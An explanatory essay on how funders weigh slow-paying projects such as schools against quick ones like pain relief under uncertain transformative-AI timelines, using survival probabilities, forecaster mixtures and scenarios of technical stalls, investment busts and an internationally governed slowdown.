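# Hedging against the late arrival of transformative AI when choosing between causes

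## What it means to hedge against late arrival

Hedging against the late arrival of transformative AI means keeping some money and effort in projects that do most of their good only if AI takes a long time to transform the world. Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two programmes in a poor country. One supplies hospitals with pain-relief medicine for three years, and each dose helps on the day a patient takes it. The other improves primary schools, and most of its benefit comes about twenty years later, when the former pupils earn more. The foundation's staff estimate that the schools do twice as much good per dollar if the world carries on much as before. A board member objects that AI will have transformed the economy before the children grow up. She may be right, but the schools could still be the better choice, depending on how likely she is to be right and how much of their benefit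 an AI-driven economy would wipe out.

Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, adopted a definition like this in 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser writes that most people who encountered the definition pictured something much smaller. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. In *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) sets a similar bar: AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord thinks it debatable whether today's systems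 already count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). He prefers the higher bar for planning because many plans need to produce results before the world changes that much.

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. A project's payoff horizon is the number of years between spending the money and receiving most of the benefit. Transformative AI arrives late for a project if it comes after the project would have paid off. An arrival in 2035 is late for the medicine, which would have paid off by then, and early for the schools, which would not. When a single cutoff is needed for all projects, late means after 2040.

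Planning for several arrival dates at once goes back at least to a talk by Owen Cotton-Barratt (2017), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who described how good strategy depends on how far off AI is. If AI is less than ten years off, someone who starts a degree and then a doctorate will be too late, and only people already well placed can do much. Ten to twenty-five years leaves time to build careers, institutions and academic fields. Over twenty-five to sixty years, today's leading figures will retire and research paradigms will change, so it matters more to build foundations well than quickly. Beyond sixty years, nobody can say what the problems will be, and the best way to help people then may be to build broad institutions that help them work it out.

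Cotton-Barratt thought it was a mistake to do only what seems useful on every timeline, because people think of some good projects only when they picture a particular scenario. He also warned against planning only for the most likely scenario, because that ignores leverage, which he defined roughly as how much a year of one's best work would change the outcome if the scenario happened. Multiplying a scenario's likelihood by its leverage gives the expected impact of working on it, and the expected impact of a single project can be calculated the same way.

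### Adding up a project's value over arrival dates

Let p(t) be the probability that transformative AI arrives in year t, and V(t) the value of the project if it does. Then

Expected value = sum over all t of p(t) × V(t),

with one more term for the possibility that it never arrives. The board member's objection amounts to saying that V(t) is zero for every early t. To see whether that is so, let b(s) be the benefit the project would deliver in year s if AI never came. Then

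V(t) = (sum of b(s) for years before t) + k × n × (sum of b(s) from year t onwards).

The first bracket contains the benefits that people have already received when AI arrives, and nothing that happens later takes these away. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (Clatterbuck and arvomm, 2025) argues that even if AI solves a problem in five years, five years of gains still count.

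The factor k is the share of the project's later effects that persists after arrival. It could be low for the schools if AI does the work the children trained for. It could be high for a programme that saves lives, since a child who survives malaria is still alive when AI arrives and may then live longer and better than expected. A commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (2022), a forum post about the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised that possibility and added that AI could take years to make much difference to the poorest countries.

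The factor n is the size of the need after transformative AI arrives, relative to what it would otherwise have been. It is zero if AI solves the problem and one if AI leaves it unchanged. It can also exceed one. Clatterbuck and arvomm give the example of biological weapons, where the main obstacle to making them is now lack of knowledge. If AI removes that obstacle, controls on the ingredients become more valuable. They also think AI could expand factory farming by making it more profitable.

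Now take the pessimistic case in which k × n is zero, so that everything due after arrival is lost. The benefit of year s then counts in exactly those scenarios where AI has not come by year s. The probability of that is the survival probability, S(s), and the formula shrinks to

Expected value = sum over all s of b(s) × S(s).

In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* (2022), Tristan Cook wrote the same expression as an integral and applied it to global health and animal welfare. He compared "fast" interventions, such as pain relief, with "slow" ones, such as education or animal welfare laws, and modeled a funder who divides money between the two each year. When he moved the date by which AGI was 50% likely from 2040 to 2030, the funder's best plan was to spend more on fast interventions. He meant the model as an illustration and warned that it was sensitive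 to its inputs, but the direction of the result follows from the formula.

A funder can use a survival curve without mentioning AI. In 2022 GiveWell discounted future benefits by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for the chance that some major change would upset its estimates. A constant yearly risk of 1.4% gives an S(20) of about 0.75. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* instead starts from one forecaster's 2022 estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Spread evenly over those eighteen years, that is a risk of 3.8% a year, which lowers S(20) to about 0.46. After allowing for other upheavals, the post arrives at a total discount rate of 7%, which cuts the estimated value of deworming charities by 45 to 46%. The post also acknowledges that a constant risk poorly describes anyone's real timeline, and that a proper model would track the probability year by year,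 as S(s) does.

### How much better the long project has to be

Suppose a long project delivers all its benefit in year T and is worthless if AI arrives sooner. Its expected value is its ordinary value multiplied by S(T), the probability that AI has not arrived by year T. If the long project is R times as good in ordinary circumstances as a short project that loses nothing to AI, the long project is better whenever R is greater than 1/S(T).

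| Survival probability S(T) | Times as good the long project must be, if early AI makes it worthless | The same, if 30% of its value survives early AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.70 |

The schools, at twice the value of the medicine, pass easily if S(20) is 0.8. At 0.4, they fail if early AI makes them worthless but pass if they keep 30% of their value. At 0.1, they fail either way. The 30% comes from a commenter on Clatterbuck and arvomm's essay, who suggested that AI might cut the value of other causes by 50 to 90% instead of destroying it. Clatterbuck and arvomm replied that no single percentage would work, because AI could raise the value of some projects. The last column shows how much even a modest remaining value matters when S(T) is low. A project that keeps 30% of its value in the worst scenarios never has to be more than about 3.3 times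 as good as its rival to pass.

For most projects, 1/S(T) is too high a bar, because part of the benefit usually comes before year T, part may outlast the arrival of AI, and the short project runs some risk of its own. But 1/S(T) is too low a bar when the short project is worth more if AI comes early, as with preparing for dangerous AI. If such work does three times as much good in early scenarios as in late ones, and S(T) is 0.4, the long project has to be 5.5 times as good as the short one is in late scenarios, instead of 2.5. Ord accepts this point for AI safety and governance. Fewer people work on them now than will later, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk that a slow project finishes too late.

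Ord applies this calculation to writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, including planning, getting a contract, writing, publication and a year or more for readers to take it up. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He therefore values a new book at 80% of what he otherwise would, so it has to be only 1.25 times as good as a quick alternative to be equally worthwhile. Before he did this calculation, he believed there was no time for another book. He had had the same worry about *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, which came out in time to bring people into the field.

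The loss is this small because Ord's timeline is long, with a median of 2038. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, gives even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. That is a lower threshold than Ord's, but someone who treated it as the deadline would halve the book's value, and the book would then need to be only twice as good as the alternative. In a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord allows for a loss of that size and says a project with ten or a hundred times the impact would easily make up for it. Few projects are ten times as good as the next best, though. Ord gives a more useful estimate in *Broad Timelines*, where he says that a person's best option, if it takes five to ten years to produce results, remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

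### Hedges and bets

A hedge is spending that does well in the scenarios where the rest of a portfolio does badly, so whether a grant is a hedge depends on what else the portfolio holds. Funding schools is a hedge against late arrival for a foundation that has put everything else into preparing for AI within three years. For a ministry that has planned its whole budget around an unchanged economy, funding schools relies on the same assumption as the rest of its spending, and the hedge would be work on early AI. A bet is a plan that does well only if one view of when transformative AI will arrive is right, and that keeps little in reserve for the others.

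Ord describes hedging against early AI as giving it somewhat more weight than its probability would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He urges governments to do more of this. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have moved from hedging against early AI to betting on it, though he admits that their full portfolio is hard to know.

A funder who cares only about expected total good, and for whom every dollar does as much good as the last, should put everything into whichever project scores highest. Diminishing returns change this, and Cotton-Barratt made them part of the case for a portfolio. Suppose S(20) is 0.4 and early AI would make the schools worthless. The schools then score 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 against 1 for the medicine, and on constant returns they get nothing. If the good done by each programme instead grows with the square root of the money it receives,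 the best split gives the schools $0.64 for every dollar that goes to the medicine, or about 39% of the budget. So a project with the lower score can still deserve a large share. One person has less to divide, and both Cotton-Barratt and Ord are content for individuals to specialise as long as the community as a whole covers the plausible dates.

A bolder claim is that wrongly betting on early AI loses more value than wrongly betting on late AI. In the foundation's case, the losses are equal. If it buys medicine and AI comes late, it gives up schools worth twice as much, so its net loss equals the value of the medicine. If it pays for schools and AI comes early, it loses the value of the medicine it could have bought. (Decision theorists call this kind of loss "regret".) The claim would hold here only if the schools were worth more than twice as much as the medicine, or if wrongly betting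 on early AI did some further damage.

Some measures that would help if powerful AI were very near would do harm if it were not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave examples in his newsletter, *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025). He wrote that extreme security at AI laboratories, compulsory testing of models before release, and loud public demonstrations of misuse might all make sense if powerful AI were very near. Otherwise, they would slow the technology, provoke a backlash or lead the public to ignore later warnings. Cotton-Barratt had made the last point in 2017, arguing that if people announce that AI will certainly come in five years and it takes twenty-five, many of those who heard them will have stopped listening by year fifteen. Clark also listed "no regret" measures that help on any timeline, such as independent testing bodies and better monitoring of the economy.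 But he thought these would almost certainly fall short if powerful AI came by 2027, so governments still have to decide whether to take the riskier measures.

Greenblatt argues for the opposite asymmetry. He thinks work aimed at early AI usually remains useful and does little harm if AI comes late, while work aimed at late AI carries over less well if AI comes early. This is plausible for technical research, because people can return to the results later. It is less obviously true of a decision to shut something down. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts that research on early scenarios builds a community that is useful in later ones, but adds that delaying some work for long timelines has downsides.

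Which mistake is worse therefore depends on the facts of each project. A city deciding whether to cancel a planned rail line because it expects self-driving cars would need to estimate whether it could still build the line ten years later at a similar price, and how many passengers the line would keep if the cars did come.

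## How likely late arrival is on current forecasts

The city would also need a survival probability, S(T), and the forecasts available in 2026 could support almost any value. Published estimates of when very advanced AI will have a 50% chance of having arrived range from 2027 to the 2050s. They differ partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they answered different questions at different times of the year.

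### Four forecasts and their definitions

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also forecast when AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, which would let it automate all white-collar work.

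The latest dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's most recent AGI forecasts, from April and May 2026.

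Ord's own distribution in *Broad Timelines* falls between these two. So do the pooled predictions of users of the forecasting site Metaculus as of February 2026, as reported in the newsletter *AGI Timelines*.

| Forecaster | Date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, if nobody substantially slows AI on purpose |
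| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 |
| Ord | Early 2026 | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of progress | 10% within 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% within 100 years |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
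| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |

The LEAP experts' dates assume that AGI comes before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% closer to 2057 than to 2050. These figures are rough, because each input is a median over many experts, and the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' own products. For example, three experts might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance of AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50%, 20% and 90%. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But each expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 30%, 16% and about 86%, with a median of 30%.

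The LEAP question also sets a demanding standard. A commercial system has to beat nine out of ten professionals at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists predict when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so someone who expects the system in 2035 but thinks experts will argue about it until 2040 should answer 2040. A forum post about an earlier LEAP question, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that predicting an event and predicting the panel's verdict on it give different numbers even when forecasters reason perfectly. The LEAP team then reworded its account of the results. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but the 80% is the probability that most of the panel will agree the system exists, not the probability that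 it will exist.

Another question in the same survey comes closer to measuring the chance of AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. It ranks AI against earlier developments, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. Counting both levels as transformative gives a 35% chance by 2040, compared with about 20% for an agreed AGI by 2039. Means and medians are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that these experts expect AI to transform the world sooner than their AGI dates imply.

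Only the AI Futures forecast was made after November 5, 2026, when METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reported that research at Anthropic had sped up sharply. The forecasters who gave later arrival dates might have since moved them earlier.

### Why the distributions lean to the right

Ord's median is twelve years away, and his 80% interval runs from three years to about 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and is known for forecasting early dates, gave some probability to much later ones at the start of 2026. According to *Broad Timelines*, he considered 2028 the most likely single year for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

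Part of the reason is that AI cannot arrive earlier than today, but nothing limits how late it can come. If a forecaster expects the remaining work to take ten years but could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the range runs from about three years to thirty, which is seven years on the early side and twenty on the late side. Unknown obstacles extend the late side further. According to *AGI Timelines*, the sceptics in the Metaculus tail think the current approach to AI needs a fundamental rethink, and nobody knows how long finding a new one would take.

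The inputs to AI research could also grow more slowly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that AI's capabilities depend on the computing power ("compute") used in training and on the efficiency of the algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments, and each discovery makes the next one harder. Steady progress has therefore required both labour and compute to keep growing. Suppose that some level of AI needs a thousandfold increase in compute and algorithmic efficiency combined. That would take three years if the combination grew tenfold a year, a little over six years at threefold, and seventeen at 1.5-fold.

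The evidence that AI progress is slowing is mixed. *METR Time Horizons* reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long a human would need for them, had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, AI100, concluded in November 2026 that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". If investors come to agree, they may stop paying for ever larger data centres. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so weaker growth in compute would not necessarily end it.

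Governments or companies could also slow AI down deliberately. Calls for a slowdown were national news by November (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but their forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, so anyone who plans with their numbers has to adjust for the possibility of one. If there is a 20% chance of a pause long enough to rule out arrival before 2028, a 50% forecast of arrival before then falls to 40%.

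### What a year without arrival should change

When a year passes without transformative AI, the probability that a forecaster gave to that year has to move to later ones. After t years without arrival, the chance of lasting another T years is

S(t + T) / S(t).

Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If January 2029 comes without such AI, dividing the remaining probabilities by their 72% total gives 49% for the next term, 18% for the one after and 33% for everything later. If January 2033 also comes without it, the share for everything after January 2037 rises to 65%. When a distribution has a long right tail, the expected remaining wait grows as years pass without arrival. Under a constant yearly risk, like the one in the GiveWell example, the expected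 remaining wait stays the same however many years have passed.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that Metaculus users in 2023 expected a weak form of human-like AI in January 2026. By February 2026, their median for "weakly general" AI had moved to around 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts that Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. If such AI has not arrived by the summer, that will be strong evidence against a forecast confined to those months, but very weak evidence against LEAP's forecast, which puts only about 1.5% on each year before 2039.

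A year in which transformative AI doesn't arrive can still bring strong evidence that its arrival is near. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the LEAP experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ladder of technologies, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance of arrival by 2028. By November, he and his colleagues put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35–65%.

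### Whether recent progress should shrink the tail

The strongest reason to expect less delay is that most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who works on career advice at 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and that AI experts did so to a lesser extent. Mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

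In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The largest miss was in mathematical research. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

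The superforecasters' median of 2047 deserves less weight than their general reputation suggests. Todd attributes his own errors to two mistakes. He expected growth to fall back to its pre-2024 rate, and he misjudged how quickly test scores climb when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who tends to make either mistake would probably also predict AGI too late.

METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They reviewed data on compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

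Cotra argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers to work far more than twice as fast. Compute for training keeps growing at its old pace, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. That takes compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Allowing for the growing difficulty of new discoveries, Cotra arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

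But the underlying measurement is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues infer a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They could not settle on why the model was wrong, which is a reason for caution about its current predictions.

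The forecasting record also provides little evidence about how quickly AI will transform the wider economy, which matters for judging how likely late arrival is. Most of the forecasts that Todd scored concern benchmarks, revenue and mathematics. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. An AI that replaced every researcher at one company would not transform the world until firms reorganised around it, and factories, hospitals and governments would take time to change. Fast progress in AI research could speed up these changes, but nobody has yet seen how quickly the rest of the economy can adapt.

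Some people who expect transformative AI to arrive late never expected slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person can have long timelines because they doubt that benchmark scores are good evidence of progress towards human-level AI. It calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Higher scores on FrontierMath are therefore weak evidence against Erdil's view, and it would be much stronger evidence if AI had taken over a large share of paid remote work.

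Ord concludes from disagreements like this one that holding a narrow distribution requires believing that equally informed people who disagree have almost no chance of being right, although in practice they are right about half the time. But one commenter on his essay thought Ord should have narrowed his uncertainty at least to something like Lifland's, and Greenblatt said that deferring to other experts would make his own distribution only a little wider and later.

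On balance, the evidence since the summer of 2026 justifies shifting substantial probability towards early dates, mostly because of METR's finding. It does not justify putting the probability of late arrival close to zero, which would require confidence that the acceleration is as large as METR's central estimate, that it will continue, and that the wider world will change soon after AI research does.

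### Mixing two forecasters

A funder who cannot decide between two forecasters can give each a weight and average their survival probabilities. If w is the weight on the fast forecaster, then

S(T) = w × S_fast(T) + (1 − w) × S_slow(T).

Suppose the fast forecaster gives AI that can automate all white-collar work a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, the middle of the AI Futures range. After allowing for a possible pause, hidden obstacles and the time such AI needs to change the economy, she puts 80% on transformative AI within five years of the end of 2026, 95% within fifteen and 97% within twenty-five. Her survival probabilities (the chances that it has not yet arrived) are therefore 0.20, 0.05 and 0.03. The slow forecaster uses the rough LEAP figures of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with straight lines in between. His survival probabilities over the same three periods are 0.92,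 0.76 and 0.59.

| Weight on the fast forecaster | S(5) | S(15) | S(25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

With equal weights on the two forecasters, the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of transformative AI around 2035 and leaves a 31% chance that it takes more than twenty-five years. Averaging the dates by which each forecaster gives a 50% chance would be a mistake. The fast forecaster's date is about the end of 2027, if transformation follows at once, and the slow one's is about 2057, so the average would be 2042.

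Nearly all of that 31% comes from the slow forecaster. If the fast one doubled her S(25) from 0.03 to 0.06, the mixture would rise by only 1.5 percentage points. The choice of slow forecaster matters more. If he used the LEAP experts' 35% probability of AI at least as important as agriculture by 2040, his S(15) would be about 0.65, and the equal mixture's S(15) would fall from 0.41 to 0.35.

The weight w given to the fast forecaster matters most. By the 1/S(T) rule, a project that pays off in twenty-five years, and that AI would make worthless, has to be a little over three times as good as its rival if the forecasters get equal weight, and more than eleven times as good if the fast forecaster gets 90%.

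A funder can also use the mixture to decide how much a new finding should change the weights. Suppose she gives the fast forecaster a 50% weight and thinks METR's finding was three times as likely if the fast forecaster is right than if the slow one is. She should then raise that weight to 75%, which cuts S(25) from 0.31 to 0.17. To raise it to 90%, she would have to think the finding was nine times as likely. That is hard to defend, because METR's own range runs from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold.

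Each year without transformative AI should lower the weight she gives the fast forecaster. If she keeps that weight at 50% now and transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2031, it should fall to 18%, provided nothing else has changed her mind. The chance of at least twenty more years without transformative AI would then be 0.55, up from 0.36 today.

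## What the world would look like if transformative AI came late

A survival probability gives the chance that transformative AI comes late, but a funder also has to estimate how much good a project would do in that case. That estimate should start from the AI systems of 2026, which already exist and will stay in use, rather than from the world before ChatGPT. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI frozen at its present level would still, over some twenty years, change the world about as much as the internet did. Many people already value AI highly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the LEAP panel's median estimate is that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month, though a minority of heavy users pulls that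 average up.

How much further the world changes depends on why transformative AI is late. The technology might stall, investors might stop funding it, or governments might hold it back. Or AI might become very capable while firms and public services take decades to reorganise around it.

### If the technology stalls or the money runs out

The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) treats it as plausible that AI will stay at about its current level until 2030, as well as that progress will be slower, steady or accelerating. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a scenario of the first kind, "Slow Burn", in which AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks, few organisations adopt it, and the economy gains very little. Job losses in this scenario stay within certain sectors, and security measures contain most of the harm.

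*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a "modest" path on which AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. On its "extreme" path, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

In a world like Slow Burn, the ordinary estimates of what a project achieves need only small corrections. Pupils still grow up to earn wages, governments still have to pay for pensions out of modest growth, and poor countries still lack clinics. Some projects would get cheaper with the help of specialised AI. In the gradual branch of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, general progress plateaus and developers turn to systems built for particular uses, which could include reading X-rays or tutoring children. But Slow Burn may understate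 how much AI would change the world even if progress stalled now, because AI has already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and most organisations have barely started to use it.

In an investment bust, unlike in a stall, the technology could still improve if somebody paid for it. Both Forethought and Ord consider a bust possible on longer timelines, but neither estimates how large it would be. A crash would wipe out shareholders' wealth, but new owners could buy the data centres cheaply. People could keep running downloadable models even if the companies that made them went bankrupt. AI services might therefore get cheaper while research on the next generation slowed. Internet use kept growing after technology shares crashed in 2000, so a bust on its own might delay transformative AI by years rather than decades.

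The more serious problem for other causes is that a bust could shrink their funding. Tax revenue would fall, and donors who hold AI shares would lose money. Forethought expects investments in leading AI companies to make the AI safety community fairly rich if AI comes very soon, but warns that those investments would do worse on longer timelines. If a foundation keeps 60% of its endowment in AI shares and they lose 80% of their value, it loses 48% of its endowment, just when schools and other slow projects have turned out to be good investments. Its shares are already a bet on early AI, even if its grants are not. It could hedge by holding other assets, or by paying for long projects in advance while the shares are still valuable.

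### Who leads, and how far AI has spread

Forethought describes three worlds that differ in when AI fully automates AI research, a lower threshold than transformative AI. It also describes the "take-off", meaning how quickly AI improves after that point.

| | Automated by end of 2027 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | Very likely the United States | Probably the United States, with a substantial chance of China | United States or China, about equally likely |
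| Leading companies | One of today's leaders | Today's leaders, companies that have overtaken them, or a government project | No forecast |
| Spread of AI | Limited outside software | A decade of use at today's level or higher | Deep in the economy and society for some time |
| Take-off | Rapid, driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

A late take-off would be slower for two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Software improvements take effect fastest, and AI will probably automate them first, so a later take-off is more likely to depend on factories. Second, if AI is late because each improvement is hard to find, later ones will probably be hard to find too.

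In *Broad Timelines*, Ord sketches a possible 2035. The United States would have held two more presidential elections. The main AI techniques might be new, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote. A burst bubble might have ruined the companies that moved first. American export controls might have pushed China into building a better chip industry, and China might have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. Unemployment could be above 10%, and the public could feel strongly about AI. People who had warned about AI risk might have lost their influence, as Cotton-Barratt feared in 2017.

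These possibilities would not all occur together. Mass unemployment is more consistent with capable AI spreading through offices than with a stall. Voters might demand strict limits on AI in the first case and regard it as an expensive disappointment in the second. Ord advises favouring plans that do not depend on today's companies and politicians, and being more open to ideas that would fail now. For example, training civil servants to understand AI depends much less on who holds office than campaigning for a particular clause in next year's AI bill does.

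Some risks also accumulate the longer transformative AI takes to arrive. Forethought points out that the years before superintelligence may carry an unusually high annual risk of engineered pandemics or war between great powers. If that risk were 0.5% a year, it would add up to about 2.5% over five years and 9.5% over twenty. Pandemic preparedness and diplomacy could therefore prevent more harm if transformative AI came late. The spread of today's AI could add to these dangers or help governments defend against them, and Forethought weakly expects it to do more good than harm.

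### If governments hold AI back

*AI 2040*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed published picture of deliberate delay. The AI Futures Project recommends the paper's Plan A but does not expect events to follow it. In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal works. Neither government trusts the other, so they first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips through customer records and the power use of large data centres. The planners think this would find 98.5% of them. The chips go to licensed data centres where each side can inspect what the other is doing. According to Kokotajlo, the first monitoring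 equipment would cost a few billion dollars.

In the early 2030s, companies keep training better models under a capability limit that both countries raise together. They publish their research, and everyone can use the results. Other countries join in exchange for access and a share of the wealth. In the mid-2030s, the two governments pause development when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Companies keep these systems in secure data centres and use them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Around 2040, once people are confident that alignment is solved, they give aligned AI control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

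Under the plan, if the agreement collapses, the governments also destroy the data centres built since it began. Otherwise, as Kokotajlo explains in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, a renewed race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. The take-off would then be faster than if nobody had paused, whereas Forethought generally expects late arrival to bring a slower one.

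Even with this slowdown, transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s under Plan A, and only superintelligence is late. GDP is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. A "citizen's dividend" pays each American $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The twenty-year school programme would lose most of its effect on wages, just as it would without the slowdown. Work on who controls AI and how governments share its proceeds would matter a great deal.

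A stricter agreement would produce a very different world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People would keep the safe AI applications they already have. The economy would look much as it would after a technical stall, with schools, clinics and climate policy still needed, but AI would dominate diplomacy because governments would have to keep inspecting one another. So a funder who raises her survival probability because she expects a treaty should first ask how capable an AI the treaty would allow.

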